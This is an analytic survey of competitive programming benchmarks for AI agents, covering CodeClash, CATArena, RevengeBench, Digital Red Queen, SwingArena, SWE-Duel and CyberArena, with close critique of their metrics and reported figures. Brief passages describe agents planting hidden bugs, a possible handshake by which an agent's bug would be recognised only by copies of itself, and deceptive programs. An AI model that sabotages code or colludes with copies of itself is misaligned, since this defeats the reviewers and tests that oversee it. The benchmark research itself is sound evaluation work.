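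Some of this drop would occur even if the models adapted well. Suppose a model plays a weak and a strong opponent equally often, winning 95% of rounds against the weak one and 45% against the strong one regardless of the previous result. It wins 70% of rounds overall, but 11 of every 12 losses come against the strong opponent, so it wins only about 49% of rounds that follow a loss to the same opponent. The recorded drops are larger than in this example, but a fair test would compare each model's win rate after a loss with its usual rate against the same opponent.

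The other difficulty is that the winner edits its code too. If both programs improve by the same amount, the weaker one keeps losing, and the agent that wrote it appears to have learned nothing. The agents did keep changing their programs. The researchers compared the BattleSnake programs that a model wrote in ten separate tournaments against the same opponent, using a similarity scale on which 1 means identical text. GPT-5's programs had an average similarity of 0.41 in the first round and 0.16 in the fifteenth. By then its programs differed greatly between tournaments, but the measure doesn't show whether they had improved.

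### Measuring improvement over rounds

*CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) bases its scoring on matches between old and new versions of the agents' programs. In its four competitive tasks, agents write programs to play gomoku (five in a row), chess, bridge and Texas Hold'em. Two further tasks have no direct opponent, and agents try to make algorithms or existing software run faster.

In the first round of CATArena, an agent gets only the task description and a minimal working example. Before each later round, it receives the leaderboard, the logs of the whole tournament, and every other agent's submitted code. The agent can therefore copy a better program, which a *CodeClash* agent cannot do in the standard setting.

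Suppose M agents take part in N rounds. Write u(i, n; j, m) for the win rate of agent i's program from round n against agent j's program from round m. The first metric, the base score, is the agent's average win rate against the other agents' first programs:

Bᵢ = [Σ u(i, 1; j, 1) over all j ≠ i] / (M − 1).

For the second metric, each program first gets an average score against every other program from every round, including its own author's other versions:

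Gᵢ(n) = [Σ u(i, n; j, m) over all (j, m) ≠ (i, n)] / (MN − 1).

The evolution score is the slope of the straight line that best fits an agent's averages over the rounds:

Sᵢ = Σₙ (n − n̄)(Gᵢ(n) − Ḡᵢ) / Σₙ (n − n̄)²,

where n̄ and Ḡᵢ are the averages of the round numbers and of the agent's scores. For the two tasks without an opponent, Gᵢ(n) is simply the program's score in round n.

An agent whose averages over four rounds are 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 has a slope of 0.10. All agents' programs face nearly the same pool, so the slope stays positive even if the agent's rivals improve just as fast and keep beating it. The slope therefore avoids the problem with comeback rates.

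Fu and colleagues chose the slope over the difference between the last round and the first because a program that crashes in one round could distort that difference. With at most four rounds, the slope only partly solves this problem. The last round has three times the weight of the third in the slope. If the program in the example scores 0 in round three, the slope falls to 0.05, and if it scores 0 in round four, the slope falls to −0.08. The penalty is partly intentional, since the researchers treat a program that fails to run as a failure to improve.

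The researchers' main finding is that an agent's skill in the first round is only loosely related to how much it improves later. Some agents with strong first programs improved little, and some that started poorly overtook others. The researchers take this as evidence that improving a program is a separate ability from writing a good one on the first attempt. They also found that agents had trouble learning from other agents' code and from their own results at the same time.

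The scoring may explain part of the weak relation, because a strong starter has less room to improve. An agent that scores 0.8 in round one and a perfect 1.0 in the next three has a slope of only 0.06. One that climbs steadily from 0.2 to 0.5 has a slope of 0.10 but still ends with a much weaker program. Luck would have a similar effect, since an agent with an unusually bad first attempt will probably do better on the next one even if it has learned nothing. Because everyone's code is visible, a weak agent can also gain a lot in one step by adopting the leader's approach, while the leader has nobody to copy. A high slope therefore shows that an agent made good use of its feedback, but not which part of the feedback helped, and is best read alongside the base score.

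Both metrics are also averages over a field, like the population return in the rock-paper-scissors benchmark, so neither shows a program's worst case.

### Programs written by people

Comparing models only with one another can't show whether any of them are good at these games. *CodeClash* also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top model in RobotRumble, against gigachad, the highest-ranked open-source bot on the game's public leaderboard. They played ten tournaments. The bot's code never changed, so the model had 15 rounds in each tournament to work out how to beat it.

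The model lost all 150 rounds of RobotRumble against gigachad. Each round consisted of 250 games, and the model's programs didn't win any of the 37,500. The researchers write in the abstract that top models lose every round against expert human programmers, which is a much broader claim than this experiment supports, because it tested one model against one bot in one game. The experiment also compared finished programs without matching the effort behind them. The model was limited to 30 commands at a time, while gigachad's author had no such limit.

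An appendix describes a more gradual test. The researchers collected 58 human-written programs from the RobotRumble leaderboard and 264 from an online Core War archive, then ranked each set by playing every pair of programs against each other. An agent starts with the code of the weakest program and moves up the ranking one opponent at a time, playing seven rounds against each. To advance, it has to win the last round and at least three of the seven. The appendix calls this threshold stricter than a majority, which doesn't match its own formula. The agent keeps its code from one opponent to the next. Its score is the rank of the strongest program it beats, and the researchers report the best of several runs.

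According to the appendix, the ranks run from weakest to strongest, so a higher score is better. Three models' scores look strange if that is right.

| Model | Core War ladder (264 programs) | RobotRumble ladder (58 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 205 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 233 | 54 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 260 | 57 |

GPT-5 Mini would have beaten the second-strongest of the 58 RobotRumble programs, and Sonnet 4.5 would be the worst of the three models. But when the models play one another, Sonnet 4.5 is rated more than 300 points above both of the others in each of these games. The researchers also describe the ladder results as broadly consistent with the main ranking and report a substantial gap between models and people. That is hard to reconcile with a small model nearly reaching the top of two human ladders.

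The results would be more consistent if rank 1 were the strongest program, because the Core War scores would then put the three models in the same order as their Core War ratings do. Sonnet 4.5 would have got past only the 60 weakest of the 264 programs, not 205. But the appendix also treats a rise from 260 to 262 as a slight improvement, which matches its stated direction. The stated direction is the one to use when quoting the scores, but the scores are weak evidence of how close models have come to human programmers unless a rerun of the ladder confirms them. The defeat by gigachad doesn't depend on the direction of the ranks.

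### Weak strategy or a tight budget

An agent may lose because its strategy was poor or because it had too few commands to carry out a good one. Thirty commands are not many for reading the logs of 1,000 games, designing a response and testing it, especially when the agent has to use some of them to reread its own notes.

The researchers had GPT-5 read records of the agents' editing sessions and answer fixed questions about them, including whether anything the agent had seen in its logs, tests or practice matches could justify its changes. GPT-5 found no such justification in more than 65% of rounds for every model except the two Claude models, and in almost 80% for o3. Many agents only read the first lines of a log or worked out their win rate, so they knew that they had lost but not why.

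Agents also explained their defeats without evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in more than 17% of rounds overall and in 46% of its BattleSnake rounds. In a typical case, an agent read only the opening of a single log, stopping well before the deciding moment, and then stated what had gone wrong.

Most models also entered new code without checking that it worked or that it beat the old version. Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds and GPT-5 in 50%, but o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only about 20%. The prompt suggested such tests, and the codebase included the software for practice matches.

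GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the eight competitors, so three of the researchers checked its judgments by answering the same questions for 100 sessions. Their majority answer matched GPT-5's in 88% to 94% of cases, depending on the question.

These habits clearly show that the agents made little use of feedback, but they are weaker evidence of why a model loses. o3 was among the most careless models by these measures, yet it finished third overall. An agent can improve a BattleSnake program without reading any logs if it already knows a standard method, such as searching several moves ahead. The judge would probably count that change as unjustified. The researchers also found no relation between win rates and several other habits, including how many files and lines an agent changed.

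The turn counts are the best evidence against blaming the turn limit for the skipped testing. GPT-5 and o3 typically stopped after about 15 of their 30 turns, usually writing that no more changes were needed. So o3 skipped most of its testing with about half of its turns left. The limit may have mattered more for Sonnet 4.5, which used about 23 turns on average, and the researchers note that some models often ran out of turns.

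The paper reports further checks in reply to this concern. It repeated the ladder test with SWE-agent, which has more tools, including a file viewer and a code search that uses program structure. For the three models in the table, four of the six scores stayed the same, and the other two rose by one and two ranks. The models hardly used the extra search tools, perhaps because the codebases were small. They also had little trouble with the terminal. More than 85% of commands ran successfully, and after a failed command the next one worked more than 80% of the time.

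Their evidence on the budget itself is weaker. The researchers point out that the ladder allows seven rounds per opponent instead of 15 and that its ranking is broadly consistent with the main one. But the ladder also uses different opponents, and the doubts about its scores apply to this comparison too. The comparison also does not vary the length of each editing session. A direct test would give agents 100 or 300 turns per round against the same opponents, but the researchers do not report one.

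The turn limit could affect an agent's behaviour even if the agent never reaches it. After every command, the agent sees how many turns it has used, and the prompt warns it not to run out while working on the game logic, so it might stop early to be safe. This could explain some short sessions, but it doesn't explain well why an agent would change its program based on a log it had barely read.

### Runs since 2025

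In March 2026, the leaderboard on the *CodeClash* website still listed only the eight original models, so its ratings describe the models of 2025. By July 2026, the *CodeClash* code repository listed nine games. The three new ones are Bomberland (in the style of the video game Bomberman), a negotiation game between companies in a supply chain, and a simulated cyber-defence task with a swarm of drones. Other developers have also adopted the format. In LLM Skirmish, models write code for a battle game and can revise it between the five rounds of a tournament.

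*Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (Zhang, 2026) reports a newer set of tournaments and tries to improve a weak model's play at BattleSnake. The open-weight Qwen3 Coder 30B often submitted broken programs and made little use of its logs before Zhang trained it on up to 430 recorded editing sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before training, Sonnet 4.5 rewrote its own explanations in those sessions to state at each step what the agent had just seen, what it concluded and what it would do next, but left the commands unchanged.

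The trained model beat its untrained version by nine rounds to three, with one draw. It then beat Qwen3 Coder Plus, which Zhang says ranked last on the original leaderboard, by twelve rounds to none. These counts leave out rounds in which all 1,000 games had the same result, which Zhang treats as a sign of a broken program. The original benchmark would have awarded many of those rounds to whichever side still had a working program.

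Zhang also tried directly training the agent to test its code, by giving more weight to sessions in which it checked the code after changing it. This mainly reduced the number of broken programs. The resulting model lost to the untrained one by six rounds to three, with three draws, and to the model trained on rewritten explanations by eleven to one, with two draws. The two methods used different training data, and each result comes from a single tournament, so these results are only weak evidence that checking code helps a weak model less than learning how a stronger one reasons about the game.

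The better of the two trained models still lost all 15 rounds to its teacher, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither side submitted a broken program in any round.

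## Writing for a known opponent and writing for unknown ones

An agent that knows its opponent can write a program that exploits that opponent's weaknesses. That program may be a *specialist*, which beats particular opponents and fails against others. A *generalist* does well against many opponents that its author did not prepare for.

Agents in a standard *CodeClash* tournament get information about their opponent only from match logs. In a smaller experiment, each agent also received a read-only copy of the program its opponent had entered in the previous round before each edit phase began. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro played one another under this rule, and each pair played ten tournaments of 15 rounds.

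### Reading the rival's code

| Model | Rounds in which it opened the rival's code | Rounds won, code hidden | Rounds won, code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.8% | 66.8% | 74.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 55.0% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 28.2% | 22.7% |

GPT-5 gained 7.8 percentage points although it rarely looked at the code. Sonnet 4.5 looked almost every time and did slightly worse than before. The researchers conclude that reading the code often doesn't necessarily help.

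The game is Core War in the paper's main text but Halite in its appendix, and the results fit Halite much better. Sonnet 4.5 is rated far above GPT-5 in Core War, so it should not trail GPT-5 when the code is hidden. In the Halite ratings, the three models are in the same order as in the table.

The experiment can't show that reading the code is useless, whichever game it used, because both sides received the code. Each win for one side is a loss for the other, so the three win rates can't all rise, and they would stay the same if reading helped every model equally. Giving the code to only one side would avoid this problem.

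Reading the code doesn't easily explain GPT-5's gain either. GPT-5 opened the code in about two of every 15 rounds. Winning all of those rounds would have raised its overall win rate by only about 4 points, unless what it learned also helped in later rounds. The gain may be luck. Each win rate comes from 20 tournaments, and rounds in the same tournament tend to go the same way. If each tournament counted as a single result, chance would typically move a win rate near 70% by about 10 points.

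The code is also one round out of date when the programs meet, because the rival edits its program at the same time. If an agent targets one specific flaw, that flaw may be gone.

This delay disappears in *open-source games*, where programs can read each other's code and respond to it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a program can be written to cooperate only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, found that language models wrote both cooperative and deceptive programs in such games. Cooperation is pointless in a two-player contest with a single winner, but deception could still help, so an agent that reads its rival's code can't always assume the code does what it appears to do.

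### Reconstructing a program from its play

An agent that can't read a program's code can try to work out the rules from the program's behavior. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models do this with 75 hidden programs.

The hidden programs, or targets, came from *CodeClash* tournaments. Rahmani and colleagues collected nearly 15,000 programs that eight models had written, removed broken ones and near-duplicates, and kept 40 for each of five games. They rated these in matches and chose the 15 strongest per game as targets. Weaker programs would have been less useful because some follow a trivial rule, such as folding every poker hand. The targets are between 29 and 443 lines long. The benchmark leaves out Core War because that game's actions don't suit its method of comparison.

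The agent starts with a simple working program and has five rounds to turn it into a copy of the target. In each round, it receives records of the target playing 20 opponents and a list of the situations where its current copy would have acted differently. It then has 30 steps to study them and revise the copy.

The agent can also run up to five experiments per round. It can't choose the target's position directly, so it writes a *probe*, an opponent whose moves should lead the target into an informative position. In one BattleSnake round, GPT-5 planned a probe that always tried its safe moves in the same order. It then noticed that the target had gone up where a snake simply seeking food would have gone left. After looking at the full board, it inferred that the target discards unsafe moves, heads for the nearest food, and prefers vertical moves when two are equally good.

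To score a copy, the benchmark takes a record of T situations from the target's own matches and asks what the copy would have done in each. If the target's action in situation t was aₜ and the copy's would have been âₜ, the *action distance* is

D = [d(â₁, a₁) + … + d(â_T, a_T)] / T,

where d is 0 for identical actions and at most 1. Because the target's play determines the situations, a copy can't improve its score by steering the game into positions where the target is easy to predict. The definition of d varies by game.

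| Game | Action | Distance d between two actions |
|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | One of four directions | 0 if they match, 1 if they differ |
| Halite | A command for each of several map cells | Share of those cells with different commands |
| Poker | Fold, check, call or raise | 1 if only one of the two is a fold; otherwise the difference in commitment |
| RoboCode | Five settings, such as speed and firing power | Average difference, each as a share of its range |
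| RobotRumble | A move or an attack for each robot | Average over robots, with 0.5 for the right type of action in the wrong direction and 1 for the wrong type |

In poker, a player with a stack of S chips who raises by b has a commitment of log(1 + b) / log(1 + S). Checking and calling count as b = 0. With a stack of 1,000, raises of 90 and 100 differ in commitment by only 0.015, while a check and a raise of 100 differ by 0.67. The copy therefore gets most of the credit when it chooses the right action but gets the size slightly wrong.

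The main result is the share of the initial distance that the agent removes,

Δ = 1 − D_min / D₀,

where D₀ is the distance of the starting program and D_min is the lowest distance in any round. An agent that gets from 0.50 to 0.14 scores 72%. Using the best round is generous, because later edits often make a copy worse. Depending on the model, this happened for 16% to 55% of the targets.

### How close the copies came

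Twelve models using the same minimal software had average recoveries ranging from 34% for GPT-oss-120b to 72% for GPT-5. Better software and more reasoning improved the results. With GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort, switching from the minimal software to OpenAI's Codex CLI lowered the average action distance from 0.15 to 0.12. High effort lowered it further to 0.08, a recovery of 83%.

A copy can score well and still play differently from the original. GPT-5 recovered 78% of the initial distance in BattleSnake, but its best copies still chose a different move in about 15% of positions. The action distance also weights every position equally, although one rare position may decide a match.

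Recovery was highest in poker and varied most in RobotRumble, where models scored between 5% and 72%. To check how repeatable such scores are, Rahmani and colleagues ran Gemma 4 31B five times on every target. In BattleSnake and poker, largely the same targets were hard in each run. In the other three games, the hard targets often changed from run to run, so small differences between models there mean little without repeated runs.

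Of the four models that did the task both with and without probes, only DeepSeek v4 Pro improved noticeably, with its average distance falling from 0.26 to 0.20 when it had probes. GPT-5's average barely changed, and GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B gained nothing on average. In BattleSnake, GPT-5.4-mini did much worse with probes (0.32, compared with 0.21 without them).

The quality of the experiments probably explains part of this. GPT-5 designed a snake that avoided walls so it would survive longer and show the target in more varied situations. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted a probe that stood still or did nothing. Some models also wasted attempts on probes that didn't run.

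Most of the useful evidence therefore came from records of ordinary matches, which *CodeClash* agents also receive. When Rahmani and colleagues cleared GPT-5's conversation between rounds, as *CodeClash* does, its recovery fell from 72% to 67%.

### Whether a copy helps to win

A faithful copy is useful to a competitor only if it leads to more wins. In a second experiment, Rahmani and colleagues asked five models to write programs that beat a fixed target. Each challenger played five rounds of 30 games and received its results after each round. It was given the rules alone, the rules and a recovered copy of the target, or the rules and the target's real source code.

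There were 20 targets, five from each game except poker. The researchers chose the targets that earlier runs had recovered most accurately, so the results show the value of good copies, not typical ones. They report 540 tournaments in the main text and 720 in an appendix. Five challengers, three conditions, 20 targets and three repetitions would make 900 tournaments, so it is unclear how complete the data are.

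All five challengers won more often with the recovered copy than with the rules alone, and more often still with the real code. The real code gave GPT-5 a clear lead in the first round, but the overall difference was small because GPT-5 without the code learned to beat the same targets from match results. DeepSeek v3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly improved without the code, so the benefit of having it lasted through all five rounds.

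Rahmani and colleagues conclude that weaker models benefit more from having code, and cite a negative correlation, for each model, between its win rate without code and its gain from having it. These correlations are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear, because each one compares the same model's results against different targets. They suggest that code helps a model more against opponents it finds hard, not that it helps weaker models more than stronger ones.

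Some of the correlation also arises because the researchers calculate the gain by subtracting the win rate without code. Suppose a model's true win rate is 50% with or without the code. If bad luck lowers its measured rate without code to 40%, the code appears to add 10 points, and if good luck raises that rate to 60%, the code appears to subtract 10. This produces a negative correlation even when the code has no effect. The changes from round to round are better evidence that weaker models benefit more, though they come from only five models.

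The prompt also told challengers that a robust program would do better than a fragile exploit. Without that advice, they might have aimed more narrowly at the target and won more often. The experiment counted wins only against the target, so it doesn't show whether the challengers wrote programs specialized to beat it.

The targets never changed either. A real rival might change its program once it starts losing, or play misleadingly while someone is studying it. Against such a rival, an agent would have reason to rely only partly on its copy, as the restricted Nash response does with its model of an opponent.

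### Evolving warriors against one opponent

*Digital Red Queen*, a January 2026 project by Sakana AI and MIT, measured how programs built against one opponent do against others. It is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place, an image biologists use for species that must keep adapting because their competitors do too.

The language model in this project, GPT-4.1 mini, receives a short manual for Redcode and an existing warrior, and proposes a changed version. A search program then tests the new warrior in battle and keeps it if it scores well enough. The model doesn't analyze the opponent, so information about the opponent affects the result only through this selection.

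The score rewards both survival and quick kills. In a battle of N warriors over 𝒯 time steps, those still alive at each step share N/𝒯 points equally. In a two-warrior battle, each scores 1 if both survive to the end, but if one destroys the other halfway through, the winner scores 1.5 and the loser 0.5. Each warrior's final score is its average over 20 battles with random starting positions.

A search that kept only the highest-scoring warrior could easily get stuck, because a small edit in Redcode often breaks a program completely, and a promising new design may do badly at first. The researchers therefore used *MAP-Elites*, an algorithm that preserves different kinds of solution. It sorts warriors into a grid by how many processes they start and how much of the core they use, and keeps the best warrior in each cell.

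1. It picks a warrior from the grid at random.
2. The language model changes that warrior's code.
3. The new warrior fights, which gives it a score and a position in the grid.
4. It enters its cell if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the warrior already there.

A slow replicator can thus survive in its own cell even if a bomber in another cell scores twice as much, and later edits may improve the replicator. When the researchers merged the whole grid into a single cell, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

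The first experiment consisted of a separate 1,000-step search against each of 294 human-written warriors. Without any search, a warrior from the language model beat only 1.7% of the human warriors on average. The evolved warriors together beat 89.1% of them and beat or tied with 96.3%. But a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% on average. The researchers attribute this to each warrior overfitting to its training opponent.

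The combined figure counts a human warrior as beaten if any of the 294 evolved warriors beats it. If each evolved warrior had an independent 27.9% chance of beating or tying with any given human warrior, ten of them would be enough to beat or tie with about 96% of the collection. Real results are not independent, since some human warriors are much harder to beat than others, but the combined figure can still be high when every evolved warrior is mediocre. The 27.9% figure is more relevant to someone who has to enter one warrior against an unknown opponent.

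### A growing history of opponents

The full method repeats the search, adding an opponent each time. It starts with a warrior w₀ and evolves w₁ against it. In round t, it looks for

wₜ = the warrior w that maximises the average of F(w; w₀, …, wₜ₋₁),

where F is the score in a battle that includes all the earlier warriors at once. The earlier warriors never change. The new champion is the best warrior that the search finds, so it doesn't have to beat every predecessor one on one. It may, for example, gain points by staying alive while the others destroy each other.

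*Digital Red Queen* ran this process from 96 human-written warriors and measured each champion's *generality*, the share of 317 human warriors it beat or tied one-on-one. Average generality rose over the rounds, although the search did not use results against those 317 to select warriors. Sakana AI's web summary of the paper presents this as a way to get robust programs without training on the test set.

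One of the best examples, Spiral Bomber Optimized v22, beat 80.1% of the 317 human-written warriors, beat or tied with 84.5%, and lost to the other 49. The researchers picked it to show what the method can produce, so its score is not typical.

They also varied how many earlier champions each new warrior had to face. Average generality rose even when each warrior faced only the latest champion. This suggests that a changing opponent can be enough to discourage narrow solutions. But each search began with all the earlier champions in its grid, so later warriors also benefited from more rounds of search. An equally long search against a single unchanging opponent would help separate the two effects.

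A longer history had a clearer effect on non-transitive cycles: increasing it from one champion to ten reduced their number by 77%. If a new warrior has to beat only its immediate predecessor, the search can go from stone to paper to scissors and back to stone. When all three are among its opponents, returning to stone gains less because stone still loses to paper.

The warriors from the 96 runs also came to perform more alike. The researchers listed each warrior's scores against all 317 human opponents, and these lists varied less between runs as the rounds went on. The code did not become more alike, as measured by a numerical representation of the source text. The researchers compare this to birds and bats evolving wings separately.

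Part of this convergence may be a side effect of improvement, because two warriors that beat nearly everyone will score similarly against each opponent even if they win in different ways. The trend is also weak. It appears only in the average over many runs, and the researchers' fitted curve implies that complete convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Within a single run, warriors also changed less from round to round as the run went on, but this is partly built into the method, because adding a second opponent doubles the number of opponents, while adding an eleventh increases it by only a tenth.

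All these experiments used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025. Early trials with larger models brought no significant improvement, but they used the same simple prompts, which gave the model no battle results to learn from. The findings therefore describe a search method and don't show how well a current agent would do if it could study its opponents and test its own ideas.

### What a fixed, visible opponent can measure

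A fixed opponent makes results easy to compare, even between models released a year apart. If the opponent's code is visible, the task tests whether an agent can read a program, find a weakness and write code that exploits it. A failure is then informative because the agent had everything it needed to prepare.

A win against a known opponent is much weaker evidence of how the submission would do against others. A strong all-round program and one that works only against a single bombing pattern can get the same score. Adding a few more visible opponents rules out the narrowest solutions, but the agent can still tailor its program to them.

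Even a long list of opponents may not be enough if the agent meets them one at a time. On the human ladders in *CodeClash*, each version of the agent's program only has to beat the current opponent. The version that defeats the 200th Core War program may lose to the 100th, particularly in a game where results form cycles. The final rank shows how far an agent can get by adapting, but it doesn't show that any one program can beat everything below that rank.

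Fixed opponents also can't test how an agent copes with a rival that reacts, since an exploit that works once will keep working. Hiding the opponent's code only partly changes this. RevengeBench agents built useful copies of opponents from records of about 100 matches, so an agent with enough practice matches can learn a great deal about a program it has never read.

Designers can detect specialists by running the finished submission against programs that the agent has never met. The difference

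G = (average score against known opponents) − (average score against unfamiliar opponents)

shows how much of the result depended on knowing the opponent, provided the two groups are about equally strong. If the unfamiliar group is stronger, G will be large even for a generalist. The unfamiliar programs also have to play differently from the known ones. A specialist would probably beat a lightly edited copy of its training opponent as well, and the difference would then wrongly suggest that it was a generalist. The filter that Rahmani and colleagues used to remove near-duplicates from their collection could help here, though it compares code, and two programs with different code can still play in much the same way.

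## Opponents that search the submitted software for bugs and security holes

In some benchmarks, the opponent searches the finished software for an input that makes it fail or lets an intruder in. The submission passes if the opponent finds none, so a pass is weaker evidence that the software is sound when the opponent is bad at searching.

Suppose half of all patches contain a flaw, and the opponent, a test writer, finds it in 30% of the flawed ones. Out of 100 patches, the 50 sound ones and 35 flawed ones survive, so 41% of the survivors are flawed. If the test writer finds 90% of the flaws instead, only five flawed patches survive, or 9% of the survivors. A high survival rate therefore suggests that the patches are sound only if separate evidence shows that the opponent is competent.

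### Contests between human programmers

Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, runs each solution on a limited set of tests during a round and on a fuller set afterwards. In a standard round, contestants who give up the right to resubmit their own solution to a problem can read rivals' solutions to it and submit an input meant to break one of them, which the site calls hacking. The site checks that the input obeys the limits in the problem statement and uses a reference solution to decide whether the rival's output is wrong. A contestant gains 100 points for a successful hack and loses 50 for a failed one, so an attempt raises their expected score only if its chance of success is above one in three. The site usually adds the inputs from successful hacks to the final tests, where they can expose the same mistake in other programs.

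The Build It Break It Fix It contests, which researchers at the University of Maryland started in the mid-2010s, applied the idea to security. Teams first wrote a program to a common specification and earned points for correct behaviour and speed. Other teams then read the source code and submitted test cases that exposed faults. A security hole earned more points than an ordinary bug, and teams that found the same bug shared the points. The teams that wrote the programs lost points for each distinct bug.

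In the last phase, the builders repaired their programs. If one repair made ten failing tests pass, the organisers treated those ten as a single bug and deducted points for it once. Without this rule, a team could have collected the reward ten times by submitting ten tests for the same bug.

### Tests written against a patch

In *SwingArena*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had one language model, the submitter, fix a bug while another, the reviewer, tried to show that the fix was wrong. The tasks are 400 GitHub issues, 100 each in C++, Go, Python and Rust. Each issue has a *golden patch*, the fix the project's human developers accepted.

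The submitter gets the issue and excerpts from the code, and writes a patch. The reviewer learns which parts of the code the patch changed most and writes a test aimed at them. Scoring uses the project's own continuous integration pipeline, the automated checks that developers run on every proposed change, such as compiling the code, running the existing tests and enforcing style rules. The submitter gains a point if its patch passes everything, including the reviewer's test, and loses a point otherwise. The reviewer gains a point if the patch fails its test, and loses one if the golden patch fails it. A battle has ten rounds, and each model plays each role in five.

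A reviewer can't win with a test that always fails, because the test would also fail on the golden patch, which is the human fix. A test that always passes doesn't help the reviewer either, because it can't expose a bug. The reviewer may not edit the program or the existing tests, and its test file must stay within a length limit and give the same result every time. The arena rejects any test that breaks these rules, and the reviewer then gets no reward.

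The rules allow a test that passes on the golden patch but requires a detail the issue never mentioned, such as the type of error the program should report. A correct patch that handles that detail differently would lose.

The main results cover GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024. Given three attempts, each model solved 55% to 59% of the issues. The models also had difficulty writing valid tests. Depending on the pairing, 28% to 41% of the reviewers' tests failed on the golden patch.

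The published win rates contradict the definition of a win, though at 89% to 100% they are far more favorable to the submitters. A submitter wins only if its patch passes every check, so its win rate can't be higher than the average share of checks its patches pass. Yet GPT-4o, playing against Claude's tests, has a win rate of 90% and a pass rate of 55%.

In all 16 pairings, the published win rate equals

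1 − R + S,

where R is the share of the reviewer's tests that pass on the golden patch and S is the submitter's pass rate. For GPT-4o against Claude, this gives 1 − 0.65 + 0.55 = 0.90. The win rates therefore appear to come from the other two figures and not from a count of battles. Under this formula, a reviewer that writes more invalid tests even raises the submitter's win rate. Xu and colleagues themselves warn that a high win rate may reflect weak tests and advise reading it together with the pass rates, which are the safer figures to use.

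The pass rates also depend on how well a search program found the relevant code for the models. It chose at most five files and 16 excerpts for each query. In a separate comparison, plain keyword search put the file that the golden patch changes among its first ten results for only 20.7% of queries, and searching over individual classes raised this to 48.7%. A model is unlikely to repair a faulty file it never sees, whatever the reviewer does. Current coding agents can open any file, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

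### Bugs that the opponent plants

In *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the opponent, called Red, writes software containing a bug, and the agent under test, called Blue, reviews it to find the bug. Red prepares each task in three separate sessions, with no memory of earlier sessions beyond what the arena passes on.

1. Red adds a feature to a real open-source project and writes tests for it. The new tests and the project's existing tests all have to pass.
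2. Red puts a bug into the feature and writes sealed tests that detect it. These have to pass on the clean version and fail on the buggy one, while every visible test still passes.
3. Red receives the change as a reviewer would, with no information about the bug, and has to repair it.

In the second step, the clean version serves the same purpose as SwingArena's golden patch, so the benchmark doesn't need a human-written fix. The third step removes bugs that nobody could find from the visible material. If Red fails to produce a valid task in five attempts, Blue gets the point.

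Blue then reviews the change without being told in the prompt that it contains a bug. Blue wins if its revised version passes the existing tests, the feature tests and the sealed tests. It can't win by deleting the new feature, since the feature tests would fail. According to the *SWE-Duel* toolkit's documentation, the score comes only from running tests, not from a language model's judgement.

In the main tournament, 11 agents competed on 15 projects for a total of 1,500 turns. Red had no valid task to offer in 281 of them. In the other 1,219, Blue repaired the bug 1,037 times (85.1%), missed it 158 times, and broke the feature or something else 24 times. The table shows six of the agents, and its percentages include the automatic points.

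| Agent | Turns won as Red (hiding a bug) | Turns won as Blue (repairing one) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI | 11.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.5 in mini-swe-agent | 10.4% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in mini-swe-agent | 18.5% | 91.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in mini-swe-agent | 27.3% | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 7.3% | 87.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in mini-swe-agent | 2.7% | 72.0% |

GPT-5.5 was the best at finding bugs. Opus 4.8 was the best at hiding them when run in mini-swe-agent, where it finished second overall, but it finished eighth in Claude Code. It had a full set of 15 tasks in both, so missing tasks don't explain the difference. But each Red (bug-hiding) score depends on just 15 bugs, each faced by ten opponents, so a few very hard bugs could account for much of the gap. A single reference agent, GLM-5.2, failed on four of the 15 bugs from mini-swe-agent and one of the 15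 from Claude Code.

Minn and colleagues checked whether the sealed tests were fair by examining 50 of the 158 turns in which Blue failed only those tests. In 45, Blue had missed the bug. In three, the tests rejected a valid repair because they required one particular error type or option, and the last two were unclear. Overly specific tests do occur, even when a test has to pass on a known good version first, but they caused only a small share of these failures.

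The self-repair step limits how hard a bug can be, because its own author must be able to find it. Stronger agents should therefore be able to set harder tasks, and there is some early evidence of this. Across tasks set by three successive GLM versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed on one of 12 from GLM-5.1, none of 13 from GLM-5.2 and six of 14 from GLM-5.3. The step also allows something like the handshake in Core War, since an author could in principle mark its bug in a way that only another copy of itself would recognise.

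Every change in *SWE-Duel* contains a bug, so the tournament doesn't measure false alarms. An agent can rewrite anything suspicious without penalty as long as the tests still pass, but human developers would soon get frustrated with a reviewer who did this.

### Attack and defence at the same time

In *SwingArena* and *SWE-Duel*, one side finishes its work before the other responds. Security teams rarely work this way, because attackers may strike while the team is still looking for the vulnerability. CyberArena, which researchers from 2077AI, UC Berkeley and other institutions released in October 2026, tests agents under these conditions. The article *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes its design and results.

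CyberArena follows the rules of attack-and-defence capture-the-flag, a common type of security competition. Two agents each run a copy of the same vulnerable service. Each copy contains a flag, a piece of secret data that proves an intruder got in. Each agent tries to break into the opponent's copy while protecting its own. Because the copies start out identical, an agent can find holes in the opponent's copy by studying its own.

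A match has three 20-minute rounds, and both agents act in real time. At the start of each round, the arena plants new targets. Some require the attacker to read data, and others require it to change data or run code. Flags from the previous round expire, so an agent can't keep earning credit for an old break-in. Patches stay in place, so an attack that worked in the first round may fail in the second, and the attacker then has to find another way in.

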